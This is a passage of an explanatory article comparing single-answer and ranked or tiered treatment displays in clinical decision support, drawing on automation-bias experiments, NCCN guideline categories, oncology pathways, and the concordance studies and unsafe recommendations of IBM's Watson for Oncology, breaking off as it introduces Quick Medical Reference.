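# Ranked treatment options with reasons versus a single best answer in clinical decision support

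## What clinical decision support can show a doctor, and why the format matters

Clinical decision support (CDS) is software that gives health professionals patient-specific information or advice about care decisions. Doctors encounter it most often when prescribing, as an alert that a new drug conflicts with an allergy or with something the patient already takes. Other programs mark suspicious areas on a mammogram, interpret a heart tracing, or propose a diagnosis or treatment. Nurses, pharmacists, therapists and the hospital staff who plan where patients go after discharge also use CDS. In a review of the risks of relying on these systems, Janhonen, Saadeh and colleagues (2025) cite a meta-analysis of more than 100 controlled trials in which computerised decision support improved the process of care and patients' outcomes.

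Clinical decision support software can help on average and still be wrong about a particular patient. Much then depends on whether the doctor notices the error, which designers can influence somewhat through the format of the advice. A single-answer output names one diagnosis or treatment and shows no alternatives. Designers can instead show several acceptable treatments, mark the preferred ones, and attach a rationale, meaning the reason for preferring, demoting or excluding an option for this patient.

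### One patient, five formats

Suppose a 34-year-old woman sees her doctor about burning urination and a constant urge to go. She has no fever or vaginal discharge, she is not pregnant, and her kidneys work normally. She almost certainly has cystitis, a bladder infection. Doctors have long called a case like hers "uncomplicated". *EAU Guidelines on Urological Infections* (Bonkat, Kranz and colleagues, 2026), the pocket edition of the European Association of Urology's guideline, replaces that word with "localised", meaning that there is no sign of infection beyond the bladder.

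The full guideline, EAU (2026), recommends four first-line antibiotics for her, lists some alternatives, and rules out two families of drugs. A programmer could display that advice in at least five ways.

| Format | What the doctor sees |
|---|---|
| Single answer | Nitrofurantoin, 100 mg twice a day for 5 days |
| Unranked list | Cefadroxil, cefpodoxime, fosfomycin, nitrofurantoin, nitroxoline, pivmecillinam, trimethoprim, trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole |
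| Ranked list | 1. Nitrofurantoin. 2. Pivmecillinam. 3. Fosfomycin, single dose |
| Tiered list with reasons | **Preferred:** fosfomycin (one dose), nitrofurantoin (5 days), pivmecillinam (3–5 days) or nitroxoline (5 days), because they work and European bacteria remain susceptible. **Acceptable:** trimethoprim, alone or with sulfamethoxazole, if fewer than 20% of local *E. coli* resist it; cefadroxil or cefpodoxime in selected cases, because they do more ecological damage. **Avoid:** aminopenicillins and fluoroquinolones |
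| Options to avoid | Aminopenicillins such as amoxicillin, because resistance is high; fluoroquinolones such as ciprofloxacin, because side effects can be disabling and long-lasting |

The single answer is good advice, but the choice is arbitrary because the EAU guideline doesn't rank its four first-line drugs. The unranked list is alphabetical, so cefadroxil comes first even though it should be much lower.

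Ranked options list appropriate treatments in order of preference, which requires evidence that the guideline does not supply. Some of that evidence came a month later, when Llor, Monfà and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical and bacteriological effectiveness of three different short course antibiotic regimens*, found nitrofurantoin the most effective treatment in their trial and single-dose fosfomycin the least. They called for fosfomycin's first-line status to be reconsidered. According to NEJM Clinician, the trial enrolled 720 women in Spanish primary care, and 74% of those on nitrofurantoin had no symptoms at day 7. But a numbered list would make the order look more certain than it is. The women on nitrofurantoin took it three times a day, while EAU's usual dose is twice a day, and patients and doctors knew which drug was being used. The trial also did not include nitroxoline, so that drug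 cannot be placed in the order.

Tiered options avoid the problem by grouping treatments into classes, such as preferred, acceptable and to be avoided, with no strict order inside a class, but someone still has to decide which treatments go in each class. EAU's table lists cefadroxil and cefpodoxime as alternatives. Both are oral cephalosporins, which EAU's text advises against choosing before laboratory results are available and allows only in selected cases. A designer has to decide whether to follow the table or the text. Classes also differ between guidelines. NICE, which writes clinical guidelines for England, makes both trimethoprim and nitrofurantoin first choices, trimethoprim wherever the risk of resistance is low and nitrofurantoin only if the patient's kidneys filter at least 45 ml a minute. EAU rules nitrofurantoin out only below 30 ml a minute, so a woman whose kidneys filter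 38 ml a minute could have it as a first-line drug under EAU's guideline but not under NICE's.

A list of options to avoid interferes least with a plan the doctor already has, such as prescribing nitrofurantoin. But it gives her little help in forming a plan if she has none.

All five formats, as drawn above, leave out treatment without antibiotics. EAU also makes a strong recommendation for this as an alternative for patients who are not elderly, as long as doctor and patient decide together. Ibuprofen or certain herbal preparations relieve symptoms in many women, and across the studies that EAU reviewed, this approach cut antibiotic use by 63%. However, it has a lower success rate and a slightly higher risk that the infection reaches the kidneys. Whether it is worthwhile depends on how the woman feels about a few more days of discomfort, which a drug table doesn't include.

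### The errors that advice can cause

Automation bias is the tendency to over-rely on suggestions from an automated system. It produces two kinds of error. In a commission error, the doctor follows wrong advice, such as prescribing nitrofurantoin to a woman with failing kidneys because the program recommended it. In an omission error, the doctor fails to act because the system gave no prompt. For example, she prescribes trimethoprim to a woman in the first weeks of pregnancy without checking, because no alert appeared.

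Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, found both errors in one experiment. They asked 120 Australian medical students in the final two years of their degree to prescribe for nine invented patients. Each case contained one dangerous prescription. In some cases the students had no decision support, in some it worked correctly, and in some it failed to flag the dangerous drug and flagged a safe one instead. Without support, the students missed the dangerous prescription in about 49% of cases. Correct alerts reduced that to 8%, and faulty support raised it to 78%. The false alerts had an even larger effect, with students withholding the safe drug in 64% of cases, compared with 7% without support. The researchers had told the students beforehand that the alerts were occasionally wrong, and had put a drug reference one click away. The students had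 little prescribing experience, so these rates probably overstate how often a practising doctor would make the same errors, but the effects in both directions are too large to dismiss easily.

Status quo bias is a tendency to keep the existing plan, and it may grow when choosing between alternatives is hard. If a colleague started the woman on trimethoprim yesterday, a screen listing four better drugs might lead her doctor to switch, or might leave him weighing the four and changing nothing. The prescribing experiments of 1995 and 2025 tested this kind of effect. Equipoise is the state in which nobody knows any available treatment to be better than another for the patient. An unordered tier may reflect equipoise, but it can also mean that the drugs involve a trade-off, such as cure rate against convenience. Where equipoise does hold, a program that names one drug has made an arbitrary choice.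 A study that scores doctors by agreement with the software will then record a mistake when a doctor picks another drug, even though she made none. Decision quality, meaning how good her final choice is by an independent standard, is the better measure.

### Counting automation bias

Automation bias is harder to measure than its definition suggests, because a doctor who agrees with wrong advice might have made the same mistake alone. Researchers usually ask doctors for a judgement without the software first, then count the cases where a correct judgement becomes wrong after wrong advice.

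Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, measured automation bias in 28 pathology experts, more than half of whom had over 15 years of experience. The experts estimated what percentage of the cells in an image of tissue were tumour cells. This percentage matters because a genetic test on a sample with too few tumour cells can give a false negative. Each expert judged 20 images alone and, after a two-week gap, judged the same 20 with an AI estimate on the screen. An answer counted as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the threshold for one common sequencing method. The researchers counted automation bias when an expert had been right alone but gave a wrong answer after seeing a wrong AI estimate.

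That happened in 38 of the 560 AI-aided assessments, or about 7%. In another 29, the AI was right and the expert corrected an earlier mistake. On this measure the AI did slightly more harm than good, although the experts' estimates were closer to the truth on average when they had it. Half the images came with a ten-second countdown. Harmful reversals were equally frequent with and without it (19 of 280 in each case), but the wrong estimates were off by an average of 28 percentage points with the countdown and 19 without.

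The 7% is a share of all assessments made with the AI, including those in which the AI was right and automation bias could not occur. The chance that an expert gives up a correct answer when the AI is wrong must therefore be higher. But some of these changes may not be due to the AI, because people who judge the same image two weeks apart sometimes change their minds unaided, and the experiment had no second unaided round to measure how often.

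A different way of counting makes the effect look much larger. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of cases correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. The lower figures cover only cases with wrong suggestions, and they are compared with right advice rather than no advice, so the drop includes both the help readers lost and the harm they suffered. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust. Neither experiment gives the "true" rate of automation bias, and because the denominators differ, 7% in one and a 60-point drop in the other don't show that pathologists are more careful than radiologists.

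Rosbach and colleagues also measured anchoring, the pull that a piece of information exerts on a later estimate. The standard formula divides how far a person moved by how far the advice would have taken them:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

An expert who first puts the tumour cells at 20%, sees an AI estimate of 40% and settles on 30% has a weight of 0.5. The experts averaged 0.51 on a version of this measure that stays between 0 and 1. Averaging your estimate with that of an equally good and independent adviser is sensible, so this figure alone doesn't show that the experts made a mistake. But it is worrying that poor AI estimates still influenced them, even though the effect was weaker.

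### Information instead of recommendations

If suggestions sway doctors in this way, one remedy would be to show information without recommending a treatment. Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2011), in *Automation bias*, reviewed 74 studies from medicine, aviation and other fields, and listed "the provision of information versus recommendation" among the design features that might reduce automation bias. Writers on CDS often cite this, so the evidence behind it should be examined.

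*Automation Bias and Prescribing Decision Support*, Kate Goddard's 2012 doctoral thesis, contains the fuller version of the review. Wrong advice raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26% compared with no advice; in the raw totals, 231 of 427 decisions were wrong with the advice and 172 of 407 without it. In the four studies that counted such changes, decisions went from right to wrong in 6 to 11% of cases, roughly the same as the pathologists' rate. For the claim about information, the thesis cites one study, Sarter (2001), of pilots dealing with ice on an aircraft. Some had a display of the aircraft's state, and others had a display of commands. When the system was wrong, the status display misled the pilots less. Goddard's explanation is that a command lets pilots skip working out the response from the problem, which is tempting under time pressure.

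The mechanism is plausible, but it is weak support for a rule about medical software. It also doesn't fully apply to ranked options, because a ranked list still recommends the drug that its designers put at the top. Another finding in the same review favors a single answer, since too much detail on the screen seemed to make biases worse, and a tiered list with reasons has much more detail than a single drug name.

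Information without a recommendation can also sway a doctor's judgement. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) reports two online experiments with 223 physicians in total. Each physician saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease, "Lyndsay syndrome". An AI had supposedly labelled half of them as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as having low sensitivity. The physician decided whether to give each patient the drug and immediately saw whether the patient recovered. The labels had no bearing on recovery. In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the second, with 118, the drug had no effect, and 70% recovered either way.

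The AI labelled some patients "highly sensitive" without recommending a treatment, and the physicians acted on the label. They treated 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 56% of the others in the first experiment, and 78% and 37% in the second. When asked afterwards to rate the drug from 0 to 100, they gave it 68 for the "highly sensitive" patients and 47 for the others, although the correct rating was 0 for both. Physicians who thought well of AI were no more susceptible than those who did not.

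Part of the problem seems to be that the label shaped the evidence physicians saw. A physician who rarely gives the drug to "low sensitivity" patients rarely sees one of them recover on it, and in both experiments those who treated more of these patients also rated the drug higher for them. Vinas and colleagues accept that deferring to the label may have been reasonable, since the physicians faced an unknown disease and an unknown drug, with no other guidance or facts about the patient. Doctors in real practice seldom have so little to go on. Because the experiments had no group that saw no labels, we also cannot tell how much of the faith in a useless drug came from the AI. Still, the experiments cast doubt on the idea that doctors will correct a system's errors as long as the contrary evidence is in front of them.

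### The case for ranked options

The argument for showing several options, with ranks and reasons, has four premises:

1. For many patients, more than one treatment is acceptable.
2. The doctor knows things about the patient that the software does not.
3. A lone answer leaves the doctor only two moves, to accept it or to reject it.
4. Ranks and reasons keep the guidance while exposing it to challenge.

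If all four hold, a ranked or tiered list should let the doctor choose a treatment using both her own knowledge and the information from the software.

The cystitis guideline shows that several treatments are often acceptable, though for some patients there is only one. The doctor may also know things about the patient that the medical record doesn't contain. Janhonen and colleagues describe an algorithm that clears a patient to go home and have physical therapy there. The patient cannot walk even on level ground, but lives in an upstairs flat with steps at the front door and more steps to the bedroom. No field in the medical record held this information, but anyone who had talked to the patient would know it. Similarly, the woman with cystitis might have vomited on nitrofurantoin when another clinic treated her last year, or be unable to take a pill three times a day at work.

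A doctor shown a single answer can look for an alternative instead of simply accepting or rejecting it. But she has to find that alternative herself, from memory or another source, when she has the least time, while accepting takes one click. Janhonen and colleagues report that researchers who studied heart tracings found that readers became less accurate when the automated diagnosis was wrong. The researchers proposed, but had not tested, displaying several possible diagnoses instead, partly to raise the odds that the right one would be on the screen and partly to keep readers alert.

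The argument depends mostly on the fourth premise. A bare drug name gives the doctor nothing to check. If the system instead shows "Trimethoprim, if fewer than 20% of local *E. coli* resist it", she may know that resistance in her town passed 20% last winter. A rationale can therefore make an error visible, but doctors may not look for one. The physicians who watched 60 patients recover or fail to recover did not change their minds, which is a reason not to assume that doctors will check.

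Consent is a separate argument for showing several options, and it does not depend on anyone catching an error. Treatment decisions belong to the patient, who can hardly choose between options that nobody mentions. In *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), the UK Supreme Court held that doctors must tell patients about the material risks of a proposed treatment and about any reasonable alternatives. It did not say who decides which alternatives are reasonable. The court answered that question in *McCulloch v Forth Valley Health Board* (2023). Neil McCulloch died in 2012 after a hospital stay with suspected pericarditis, an inflammation of the sac around the heart. His family argued that the cardiologist should have discussed anti-inflammatory drugs such as ibuprofen with him. She had not considered them appropriate because he was not in pain when she saw him, and other cardiologists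 supported that view.

The court found for the health board. Doctors use professional judgement to decide which alternatives are reasonable, and a doctor meets the standard if a responsible body of medical opinion supports her selection. In the judges' example, ten treatments are possible and the doctor, with such support, considers four reasonable. She need not mention the other six, but she must tell the patient about the advantages, disadvantages and risks of all four, not just the one she favours.

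A CDS program that gives a single answer does not help the doctor with the conversation that the law requires, while a tiered list comes close to being an agenda for it. The doctor must still decide which treatments are reasonable alternatives and answer for that decision, because whether a program lists a drug does not settle the question. For the woman with cystitis, a doctor who follows EAU would presumably discuss the four first-line drugs and treatment without antibiotics. A program that listed only antibiotics would omit the option on which her own preferences matter most. The judgment concerns what doctors owe patients and sets no rules for software. In the United States, whether a program gives one recommendation or a list also bears on whether it counts as a medical device.

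Critics of the list have four main objections:

- **Overload:** a doctor with eight options and eight reasons in front of her may read none of them properly, or may put off the decision.
- **Lost time:** even a well-made list takes longer to read than one line, and a doctor sees many patients in a day.
- **Anchoring on the first item:** if she simply takes whatever stands at the top, the list works as a single answer with extra text underneath.
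- **Dilution of a correct answer:** when the software's first choice is right, every alternative beside it is a chance to pick something worse.

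## Cancer treatment lists: NCCN preference categories and Watson for Oncology

Cancer doctors in the United States already choose drugs from tiered lists. The National Comprehensive Cancer Network (NCCN), an alliance of leading American cancer centres, publishes guidelines for almost every cancer. They typically offer several regimens (drugs or drug combinations given on a set schedule) for the same situation. According to NCCN's *The Room Where It Happens* (2025), a slide deck for trainee oncologists, well over 85% of Americans belong to health plans that use the guidelines. A regimen's tier can therefore affect whether a patient's insurer pays for it.

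### How NCCN labels a regimen

Each guideline has a panel of specialists from the member centres, plus a patient advocate whenever possible. According to NCCN's *Development and Update of Guidelines*, each centre gets one vote, even if it sends two people, and the advocate also gets one. The panel votes on any change that concerns a drug. In most guidelines, a drug regimen gets two labels. The evidence category reflects the strength of the evidence and the share of the panel that considers the regimen appropriate. The preference category compares the regimen with the alternatives.

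| Label | What it means |
|---|---|
| Category 1 | High-level evidence, such as a randomised phase 3 trial; at least 85% of the panel considers the regimen appropriate |
| Category 2A | Lower-level evidence; at least 85% support |
| Category 2B | Lower-level evidence; at least 50% but less than 85% support |
| Category 3 | Any level of evidence; major disagreement over whether the regimen is appropriate |
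| Preferred | Superior efficacy, safety and evidence and, when appropriate, affordability |
| Other recommended | Somewhat less effective, more toxic, less mature data, or much less affordable for similar outcomes |
| Useful in certain circumstances | For selected patients, whom the recommendation defines |

A regimen can be preferred without strong evidence. NCCN's citation guidance gives "Category 2A, Preferred" as a model phrase, and most NCCN recommendations are category 2A. Categories 2A and 2B differ only in how the panel voted. If a panel casts 30 votes, five votes against a regimen are enough to move it from 2A to 2B. Most health plans cover categories 1 and 2A but only some cover 2B, so the fifth vote could leave patients without coverage for the regimen.

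NCCN's lists group regimens into tiers but don't rank them within a tier unless the panel specifies otherwise. They have no tier for treatments to avoid. NCCN considers every treatment on the list appropriate, which is hard to reconcile with category 3, where the panel disagrees about whether a treatment is appropriate.

The labels give doctors less of a rationale than they seem to. "Other recommended" could mean that a regimen works less well, or that it works just as well but costs far more. A well-insured patient would care a lot about efficacy but not about cost. To find out which reason applies, the doctor has to read the guideline's discussion section, but NCCN can publish a new list before updating the discussion, and it watermarks discussions that are out of date. Some guidelines also come in a version with "Evidence Blocks", in which panel members score each regimen from 1 to 5 on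 efficacy, safety, quality of evidence, consistency of evidence and affordability. These scores are closer to what a doctor needs because they separate the reasons that the tier combines.

Industry money is a concern because the NCCN list has so much influence over drug sales. NCCN takes no industry funding for its guidelines, but panel members may receive up to $20,000 a year from one company and $50,000 in total. Members with ties to a drug's owner must sit out both the discussion and the vote on that drug. A doctor who leads a national trial of a drug may discuss it but not vote on it. NCCN publishes the vote totals.

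### A lung cancer example

Take a patient with advanced non-small-cell lung cancer, the most common kind, whose tumour has a mutation in a gene called EGFR that drives its growth. Her doctors find the mutation before treatment begins. OncLive's *Experts Unpack the Most Notable NCCN Guideline Changes Heading Into 2026* describes several changes to her options:

| Situation | Regimen | NCCN label |
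|---|---|---|
| First treatment | Amivantamab plus lazertinib | Category 1, preferred |
| First treatment | Lazertinib alone | Useful in certain circumstances |
| Cancer has progressed on osimertinib, with multiple lesions | Amivantamab plus lazertinib, if she has not already had it | Useful in certain circumstances |

Lazertinib and osimertinib are pills that block the EGFR protein, and amivantamab is an antibody. The same combination appears in two different tiers because the tier depends on the situation as well as the drugs. Software that stored "preferred" as a property of the regimen alone would get the third row wrong.

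A "preferred" rating also can't settle whether longer survival is worth more side effects for a particular patient. In MARIPOSA, the trial behind the combination, 60% of patients who received it were alive after three years, compared with 51% of those on osimertinib alone. But 80% had severe side effects, compared with 52%. In another trial, FLAURA2, adding chemotherapy to osimertinib raised median survival from 37.6 to 47.5 months, again with more side effects. Neither trial compared the two combinations with each other. A fit 50-year-old might well accept the extra toxicity for a better chance of being alive in three years, while a frail 82-year-old who lives far from the clinic might prefer osimertinib alone, which is a daily pill.

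### Pathways: one regimen per situation

To build an oncology pathway, a hospital group, insurer or software company starts from a list like NCCN's and usually cuts it down to one regimen for each situation. Its committee typically compares effectiveness first, then toxicity if the regimens work equally well, and then cost. The doctor enters the type and stage of cancer, sees the pathway regimen, and either orders it or records why she is ordering something else. The pathway's operator tracks adherence, the share of patients who get the pathway regimen.

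Cost is the most obvious reason for doing this, since two regimens with similar results can differ in price by tens of thousands of dollars. Choosing the less toxic of two equally effective regimens spares patients side effects. Pathways should also reduce unwarranted variation, the differences in treatment that come from doctors' habits rather than patients' needs. Nurses and pharmacists who handle the same few regimens every week presumably make fewer mistakes with them.

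*Cost Effectiveness of Evidence-Based Treatment Guidelines for the Treatment of Non-Small-Cell Lung Cancer in the Community Setting* (Neubauer et al., 2010) compared 1,409 patients in a network of American practices. Outpatient care over 12 months cost an average of $18,042 for patients on the pathway and $27,737 for those off it, with no detectable difference in survival. The study was not randomized, and doctors may have left the pathway for the patients who were hardest to treat, which would explain some of the saving.

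Adherence is also a poor measure of care, because it goes up whenever a doctor follows the pathway, even when she should not have. For this reason, programmes commonly aim for about 80% adherence instead of 100%. Doctors can also have a financial reason to accept the single answer, on top of any automation bias. In 2014 the insurer WellPoint, soon renamed Anthem, began paying oncologists $350 a month for each patient on one of its pathway regimens.

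### Watson for Oncology

IBM's Watson for Oncology also listed treatment options, but tried to tailor them to the individual patient. Suwanvecho, Suwanrusme and colleagues (2021) report in *Comparison of an oncology clinical decision-support system's recommendations with actual treatment decisions* that its breast cancer module could use 270 attributes, including other illnesses, genetic results and earlier treatments. IBM designed the system to read free text in medical records, but in several published studies staff read the records and entered the details by hand. In *The first steps in the evaluation of a "black-box" decision support tool*, Keikes, Medlock and colleagues (2018) took ten minutes to enter their first colon cancer case and about a minute and a half after practising on 20.

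Specialists at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York trained Watson for Oncology. *Differential impact of cognitive computing augmented by real world evidence* (McNamara, Goldberg and colleagues, 2019) describes the process for breast cancer. Watson produced options for more than 550 test cases, the specialists scored the options, and IBM used the scores to adjust the system. Watson also drew on more than 300 journals and textbooks.

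Watson for Oncology showed doctors treatment options in three colours. Green meant "recommended", the approach that Memorial Sloan Kettering preferred. Yellow or orange meant "for consideration", an alternative with evidence behind it. Red meant "not recommended", because of a contraindication or strong evidence against the treatment. Watson attached published studies and information on side effects, and could link to the relevant NCCN guideline. IBM advertised "a ranked set of treatment options along with the rationale and supporting evidence".

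Watson had nearly everything that advocates of ranked options ask for, including a tier for options to avoid, which NCCN lacks. Its weakness was the rationale. Keikes and colleagues call Watson a black box because users could not see how it reached its advice. A doctor could read a study that supported the green regimen, but she couldn't check the reasoning for rating it green and another regimen yellow.

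### How agreement reached 93%

Researchers mostly judged Watson by concordance, the share of cases in which its recommendations matched the doctors'. The best-known result comes from *Watson for Oncology and breast cancer treatment recommendations* (Somashekhar, Sepúlveda and colleagues, 2018). The study compared Watson's recommendations for 638 breast cancers with those of the Manipal hospital tumour board in Bengaluru, India, a group of specialists who decide on treatment together. It reported 93% agreement.

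Coiera (2018), in *Journal Review*, disputes that number and accepts only the researchers' first comparison, which used the board's original decisions. In that comparison, Watson rated the board's treatment green in only 46% of cases, and green or yellow in 73%. The 93% came after the board reconsidered the cases in which it had disagreed with Watson, without seeing Watson's advice. The researchers had a sensible motive, since some of the original decisions were two years old and new drugs had arrived. But the board did not reconsider the cases in which it had agreed, so the score could rise but not fall.

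Other hospitals also got much higher scores by counting the yellow tier. *Concordance assessment of Watson for Oncology in breast cancer chemotherapy* (Pan et al., 2019) and *Concordance Between Watson for Oncology and Multidisciplinary Teams in Colorectal Cancer* (Mao et al., 2020) covered patients in China. *Concordance Rate between Clinicians and Watson for Oncology among Patients with Advanced Gastric Cancer* (Choi, Chung et al., 2019) covered patients in South Korea. McNamara and colleagues asked three American breast cancer specialists to choose treatments for up to 88 cases each. *Use and accuracy of decision support systems using artificial intelligence for tumor diseases* (Oehring, Ramasetti et al., 2023) gives the split after Manipal's second review.

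| Study | Cases | Green | Yellow | Reported as agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Somashekhar and colleagues, breast, first comparison | 638 | 46% | 27% | 73% |
| Somashekhar and colleagues, breast, after second review | 638 | 62% | 31% | 93% |
| Pan and colleagues, breast | 1,301 | 25.1% | 44.3% | 69.4% |
| Mao and colleagues, colorectal | 175 | 44.0% | 22.9% | 66.9% |
| Choi and colleagues, stomach | 65 | 41.5% | 46.2% | 87.7% |
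| McNamara and colleagues, breast | 223 choices | 78.5% | 9.4% | 87.9% |

*A meta-analysis of Watson for Oncology in clinical application* (Zhou, Zeng and Li, 2021) pooled 1,738 cases from seven studies. Watson marked the doctors' treatment green (recommended) in 55.2% of cases, yellow (for consideration) in 28.9% and red (not recommended) in 9.6%, and did not list it in the other 6.3%. Two studies by Somashekhar's group supplied 1,000 of the cases, so the pool is less varied than the number of studies suggests.

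A longer list is more likely to contain the doctor's choice by luck. Suppose there are ten possible treatments and Watson colours two green and four yellow. Someone who picked one of the ten blindly would hit green 20% of the time, and green or yellow 60% of the time. The usual correction for luck is:

corrected agreement = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

With the figures from Manipal's first comparison, green alone gives (0.46 − 0.20) / 0.80 = 0.325. Green and yellow together give (0.73 − 0.60) / 0.40 = 0.325. Including yellow raises the reported score by 27 points but leaves the corrected score unchanged. The list lengths in this example are made up because the Manipal paper doesn't give the real ones. If Watson had coloured only two options yellow, the corrected score would have risen to 0.55. Coiera complains that readers can't tell which situation applies.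 He suggests reporting how far down the list the doctors' choice appeared, as researchers do when they evaluate search engines.

Watson classed yellow options as acceptable, so the combined score is a useful measure of how often Watson rated the doctors' plan at least acceptable. But "93% agreement" sounds like a measure of how often Watson would have selected the same plan.

### Agreement and decision quality

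Even a perfect measure of agreement would not show whether patients got the right treatment, because Watson and the doctors can agree on a wrong treatment or disagree without either being wrong. Choi and colleagues found that many of the disagreements in their Korean hospital came from differences between health systems. Korean doctors routinely use a drug called S-1 that American doctors do not, and the national insurance scheme did not cover some of the regimens that Watson put in green. Three patients wanted to join clinical trials instead.

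Keikes and colleagues found that whether Watson's chemotherapy advice counted as wrong depended on which country's guideline they used. They created 190 hypothetical colon cancer patients who had already had surgery and compared Watson's advice with the Dutch guideline. Watson recommended chemotherapy that the guideline did not support in 36% of cases, and listed such chemotherapy for consideration in another 51%. When they compared the same advice with NCCN's guideline, they found no such cases.

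Agreement scores can also leave out some of a program's benefits. MATE, a British program that gave breast cancer teams a ranked list of options with evidence, agreed with the team in 93.2% of 1,056 cases. Wu, Aseem and colleagues (2026) report in *Leveraging artificial intelligence to support surgical oncology multidisciplinary team decision-making* that it also identified 61% more patients who could join a clinical trial.

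Suwanvecho and colleagues used a better method at a hospital in Bangkok. They paired the treatment each patient had received with Watson's green option, and the two were identical in 166 of 313 pairs. For the other 147, a panel of experienced oncologists judged whether each treatment was acceptable without knowing its source. The panel found Watson's option unacceptable in 75 pairs and the doctors' in 47. Both counts include 28 pairs in which neither treatment was acceptable. In one of those 28, a case of rectal cancer, the panel considered both treatments out of date.

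Those 28 pairs are a good argument against treating doctors' decisions as the correct answers. But the study's panel came from the same hospital and defined "acceptable" as consistent with the hospital's practices, which probably favoured the hospital's doctors. The panel also did not review the 166 identical pairs, any of which could have been out of date too.

### Unsafe recommendations and the end of the product

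In July 2018 the medical news site STAT published a report on internal IBM documents that described "multiple examples of unsafe and incorrect treatment recommendations". In one example, Watson proposed chemotherapy plus bevacizumab, which can cause fatal bleeding, for a 65-year-old man with lung cancer and severe bleeding. Memorial Sloan Kettering said that this was a test and not a real patient, and *Some Cancer Treatment Recommendations From IBM's Watson Were Unsafe, Report Finds* (Morris, 2018) noted that no patients had come to harm. But the Bangkok panel later rejected a Watson regimen for another lung cancer patient, partly because the bevacizumab in it carried a risk of bleeding.

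According to Becker's Hospital Review's *IBM's Watson recommended 'unsafe and incorrect' cancer treatments, STAT report finds*, the documents blamed IBM's engineers and Memorial Sloan Kettering for training Watson on a few hypothetical patients and a few specialists' preferences instead of on real patients and guidelines. Publicly, however, IBM said that the recommendations drew on data from real patients and that 230 hospitals used the system, as quoted in Advisory Board's *IBM's Watson recommended 'unsafe and incorrect' treatments for cancer patients, investigation reveals* (2018). KFF Health News' *Supercomputer Watson Gave Erroneous And Unsafe Cancer Treatment Advice For Patients* (2018) reports that IBM executives knew about the flaws.

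If the documents are right, the rationale for the green tier was misleading. The studies listed beside a regimen implied that its placement was based on the literature, but a handful of New York specialists may have influenced it more. McNamara and colleagues found a hint of this influence. One of their three breast cancer experts had worked at Memorial Sloan Kettering, and she chose the green option 84% of the time, compared with 75% for the other two. With three doctors, that difference could easily be chance.

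IBM no longer sells Watson for Oncology. In January 2022 it agreed to sell Watson Health's data and analytics business to the investment firm Francisco Partners, which renamed the business Merative.

### Did the tiers help doctors notice errors?

Becker's Hospital Review reports that IBM's own medical specialists and its customers had flagged the bad recommendations. But nobody knows how many others they missed, and doctors might have caught a dangerous drug just as easily if it had been the only option Watson showed.

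The study by McNamara and colleagues gets closest to an answer, because it recorded doctors' choices before and after they saw Watson's options. The display also showed which treatments similar patients had received elsewhere and how long they had lived. The breast cancer experts changed 6.4% of their choices. Ten oncologists who mainly treated other cancers changed about 39%. Their 339 choices moved like this:

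| Colour of the chosen treatment | Before seeing Watson | After |
|---|---|---|
| Green | 212 | 298 |
| Yellow | 44 | 25 |
| Red | 83 | 16 |

McNamara and colleagues describe this as an improvement, and much of it may have been, since doctors who don't treat breast cancer presumably choose some poor regimens for it. But the study measured quality only by Watson's own colours, so a doctor who switched from a good treatment to a bad one that Watson marked green would have counted as improving. The way to check whether this happened would be to look at the seven cases in which at least two of the three experts disagreed with Watson. The experts did not change their minds about those cases after seeing Watson's advice, but the published results don't show what the other oncologists chose.

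The number of doctors choosing treatments in the yellow row fell by almost half, even though Watson rated those treatments acceptable. That is worrying if a list is meant to keep doctors thinking about alternatives. Some of the changes may have been for good reasons, but the overall pattern is what one would expect if doctors mostly chose the top option and, as critics object, treated the list as a single answer. The study can't prove this, because no group saw only the green option.

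In other settings, doctors rarely changed their decisions after seeing Watson's options. Oehring and colleagues cite a Chinese study of 1,977 breast cancer cases in which doctors did so in only 5%. The change rate alone doesn't show whether they were right to keep their original decisions, because that depends on how often Watson was correct when it disagreed with them.

### Newer tiered systems

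Developers have kept the tiers since Watson, but many now build them from local guidelines. Wu and colleagues reviewed 59 studies of cancer decision software in July 2026, including 26 on Watson, whose agreement with doctors ranged from 23.2% to 95.8%. EasyOncology, a newer program tested in Germany, turns guidelines into decision trees. In 1,873 prostate cancer cases, the tumour board's choice was in the program's "recommended" tier 93.6% of the time and in its "for consideration" tier another 5.4%. Very little of the 99% total therefore came from the looser tier, unlike with Watson's scores. However, a board that follows the guidelines will naturally agree with software that encodes them, and a doctor's judgement matters most when a patient needs something else.

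In China, the CSCO AI program combines guidelines with expert consensus and patient data. Its recommendations matched doctors' choices in 80.4% of 537 breast cancer cases. The Chinese Society of Clinical Oncology, whose guidelines the program uses, grades its recommendations in three levels, much as NCCN does. Other developers are moving away from fixed tiers. For example, a 2026 lung cancer system gives conditional strategies.

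These programs may well give better advice than Watson did, particularly outside the United States. It is much less clear whether doctors would catch the programs' mistakes. Wu and colleagues included only studies that measured agreement or accuracy, and excluded those that looked solely at how the software changed doctors' behaviour.

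## Quick Medical Reference: how a diagnosis's place on the list affects doctors

Long before Watson, researchers studied how doctors respond to ranked lists by using programs that suggested diagnoses instead of treatments. One of the best known was Quick Medical Reference (QMR). A doctor entered a patient's symptoms, signs and test results, and QMR returned a long list of diseases with the best match at the top. Diagnosis suits this research because definitive tests can confirm one correct diagnosis for a case. Researchers can then record where that diagnosis ranked on the list and whether it was the doctor's final diagnosis.

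### How QMR ranked diseases

QMR descended from INTERNIST-1, a program that the computer scientist Harry Pople designed at the University of Pittsburgh in the early 1970s to capture the diagnostic skill of Jack Myers, who chaired the university's department of internal medicine. A consultation took 30 to 90 minutes, too long for most clinics. In the first version, the doctor also had little to do except type in data and wait for a diagnosis. Its developers later mocked this as the "Greek Oracle" model, and in the mid-1980s they replaced INTERNIST-1 with QMR, which let the doctor do more, such as ask for a side-by-side comparison of two diseases.

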